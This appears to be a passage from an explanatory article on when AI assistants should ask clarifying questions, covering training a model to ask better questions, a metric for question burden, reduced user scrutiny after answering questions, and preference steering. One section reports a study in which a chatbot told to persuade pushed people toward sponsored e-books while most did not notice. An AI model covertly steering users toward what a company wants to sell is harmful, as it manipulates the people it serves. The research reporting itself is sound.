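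Suppose someone requests a picture of a family at breakfast for a furniture catalogue. The right table is worth 8 points to them and the right food 2. The assistant has two equally likely guesses about each, so it can expect 4 + 1 = 5 points without asking. Asking about the table raises this to 8 + 1 = 9, so that question has a value of 4. Asking about the food raises it to 4 + 2 = 6, so that question has a value of 1. If the assistant were already 90% sure about the table, asking about it would add only 0.8 points, and asking about the food would be better.

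An assistant doesn't know these numbers in advance, so Pranav M R and colleagues used trial and error to train a small model, Qwen3-8B, to ask valuable questions. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from each and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. The model questioned a simulated user who knew the full description, and its reward was the share of hidden details that appeared in its final version.

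When the model could ask one question per hidden detail, it recovered 27.7% of the details before training and 78.2% afterwards. When it could not ask anything, it recovered about 14% both before and after, so it had learned to ask better questions, not just guess better. When it had to decide for itself when to stop asking, it tended to stop too early and recovered fewer details.

The training also helped with real people. In a study, 76 people each wrote a request for an image that would match a photograph, then answered as many of the assistant's questions as they liked, up to 15. They answered 2.81 questions on average with the trained model and 4.90 with the untrained one, and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. The resulting images were slightly closer to the photographs with the trained model. Its questions were about 21 words longer, and people's answers were about 17 words longer.

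Participants could look at the photograph throughout, so they could check the answers to most questions. The study therefore shows that a model can learn to recover details people leave out, but it doesn't show that a model can help someone who is still deciding what they want.

### What a question costs

Longer questions may be a reasonable price for fewer of them. Zhang and colleagues measure the burden of a conversation by giving every question a cost of 1, plus up to 1 for being hard to read and up to 1 for being pointless:

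cost = Σ [1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)]

A language model rates each of the assistant's questions on how easy it is to read (*r*, from 0 to 20) and how useful its answer is likely to be (*v*, from 0 to 10). A perfectly clear question that only the user can answer gets a penalty of 1. If the assistant asks it again after getting the answer, *v* drops to 0 and the penalty rises to 2.

Two annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. In 75% of their judgements, they found the conversation with the higher cost more tiring. Usefulness alone predicted these judgements almost as well (74%), while the number of words in the questions did little better than chance (57%). Pointless questions seem to tire people more than long ones, although these annotators only read the conversations and didn't answer the questions themselves.

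Zhang and colleagues also limited how many questions the models could ask.

| Limit | Reduction in the cost to the user | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 question | 73% | 49% |
| 2 questions | 52% | 71% |
| 3 questions | 36% | 80% |

Telling the models to ask sparingly reduced the cost by only 16%. But a strict limit on questions is not always right. In a shopping task where each simulated user withheld about seven requirements, the models drew out only 31.1% of them even with no limit. For those models, improving the questions mattered more than reducing their number. The right number also depends on how long the answers will be useful. Three extra questions are a nuisance for one dinner suggestion but a small burden for an email filter that will run for a year.

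Questions can also make people check the result less carefully. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. Half answered two questions before each recommendation. Two in three recommendations broke one of the requirements in the person's instructions.

People who had answered questions felt better understood. They spent 55 seconds reading each recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for people who had not answered questions. They also accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% for the other group. Part of that difference is reasonable, because their recommendations matched the preferences they had just stated. They accepted more of the correct ones too.

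However, they were most likely to accept a fault in a part of the recommendation that a question had covered. For example, someone with a one-week deadline might say they want to install the lock themselves, and the assistant recommends a lock they can install but that takes two weeks to arrive. People accepted 60% of recommendations with this kind of fault, compared with 43% when the fault was in a part no question had covered. They also pointed out the fault less often (23% compared with 37%). These faults broke explicit requirements, so a wrong generalization, which breaks no written rule, would probably be even easier to miss.

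### Helping or steering

An assistant that helps someone form a preference also influences it, because the assistant chooses which examples to show and which facts to explain. A shopper who sees three wool sweaters and one cotton one may decide they like wool. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant has more influence when users start with no direction. They leave this case out of their model by assuming that the assistant can only uncover what a user is already inclined to want. The shopping benchmark leaves it out too, since every simulated shopper has a fixed target.

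A user's satisfaction doesn't prove that an assistant has found their real preferences. One participant in the study by Kim and colleagues said that the trained model "anticipated what I was thinking". The model may have correctly predicted what the participant already wanted, or the participant may have come to want what it suggested.

Li and colleagues looked for signs that GPT-4's questions had influenced people. They compared how often people said "yes" to each test case in two groups, one that had answered the questions and one that had written a description unaided, and saw no shift. But they compared only the groups' averages, which could have stayed the same if the questions had made some people stricter about stealing bread and others more lenient. There was also no reason for GPT-4's questions to favour any particular answer.

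A company's assistant may steer people toward products the company wants to sell. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 people chose an e-book to keep. The researchers had randomly chosen a fifth of the books to count as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. With a chatbot that only listed them first, 26.8% did. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people, the share rose to 61.2%, but only 22.3% of participants reported noticing any steering. When the researchers added a "Sponsored" label and a warning, the share was 55.5%, which was not a significant change.

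Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as the others did. When they learned about the sponsorship, the share who kept their books fell by only about 5 percentage points. The chatbot was deliberately persuading people, so the result shows how far a conversation can move their choices but doesn't measure the effect of an ordinary clarifying question.

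Randomly varying the examples would be a more direct test of influence. If people come to prefer wool after seeing mostly wool sweaters, and cotton after seeing mostly cotton ones, the examples created at least part of the preference. An assistant can't entirely avoid influencing a user who starts with no preference. But it could record which preferences the user stated unprompted and which appeared only after its suggestions, and ask about the second kind again before treating them as settled.
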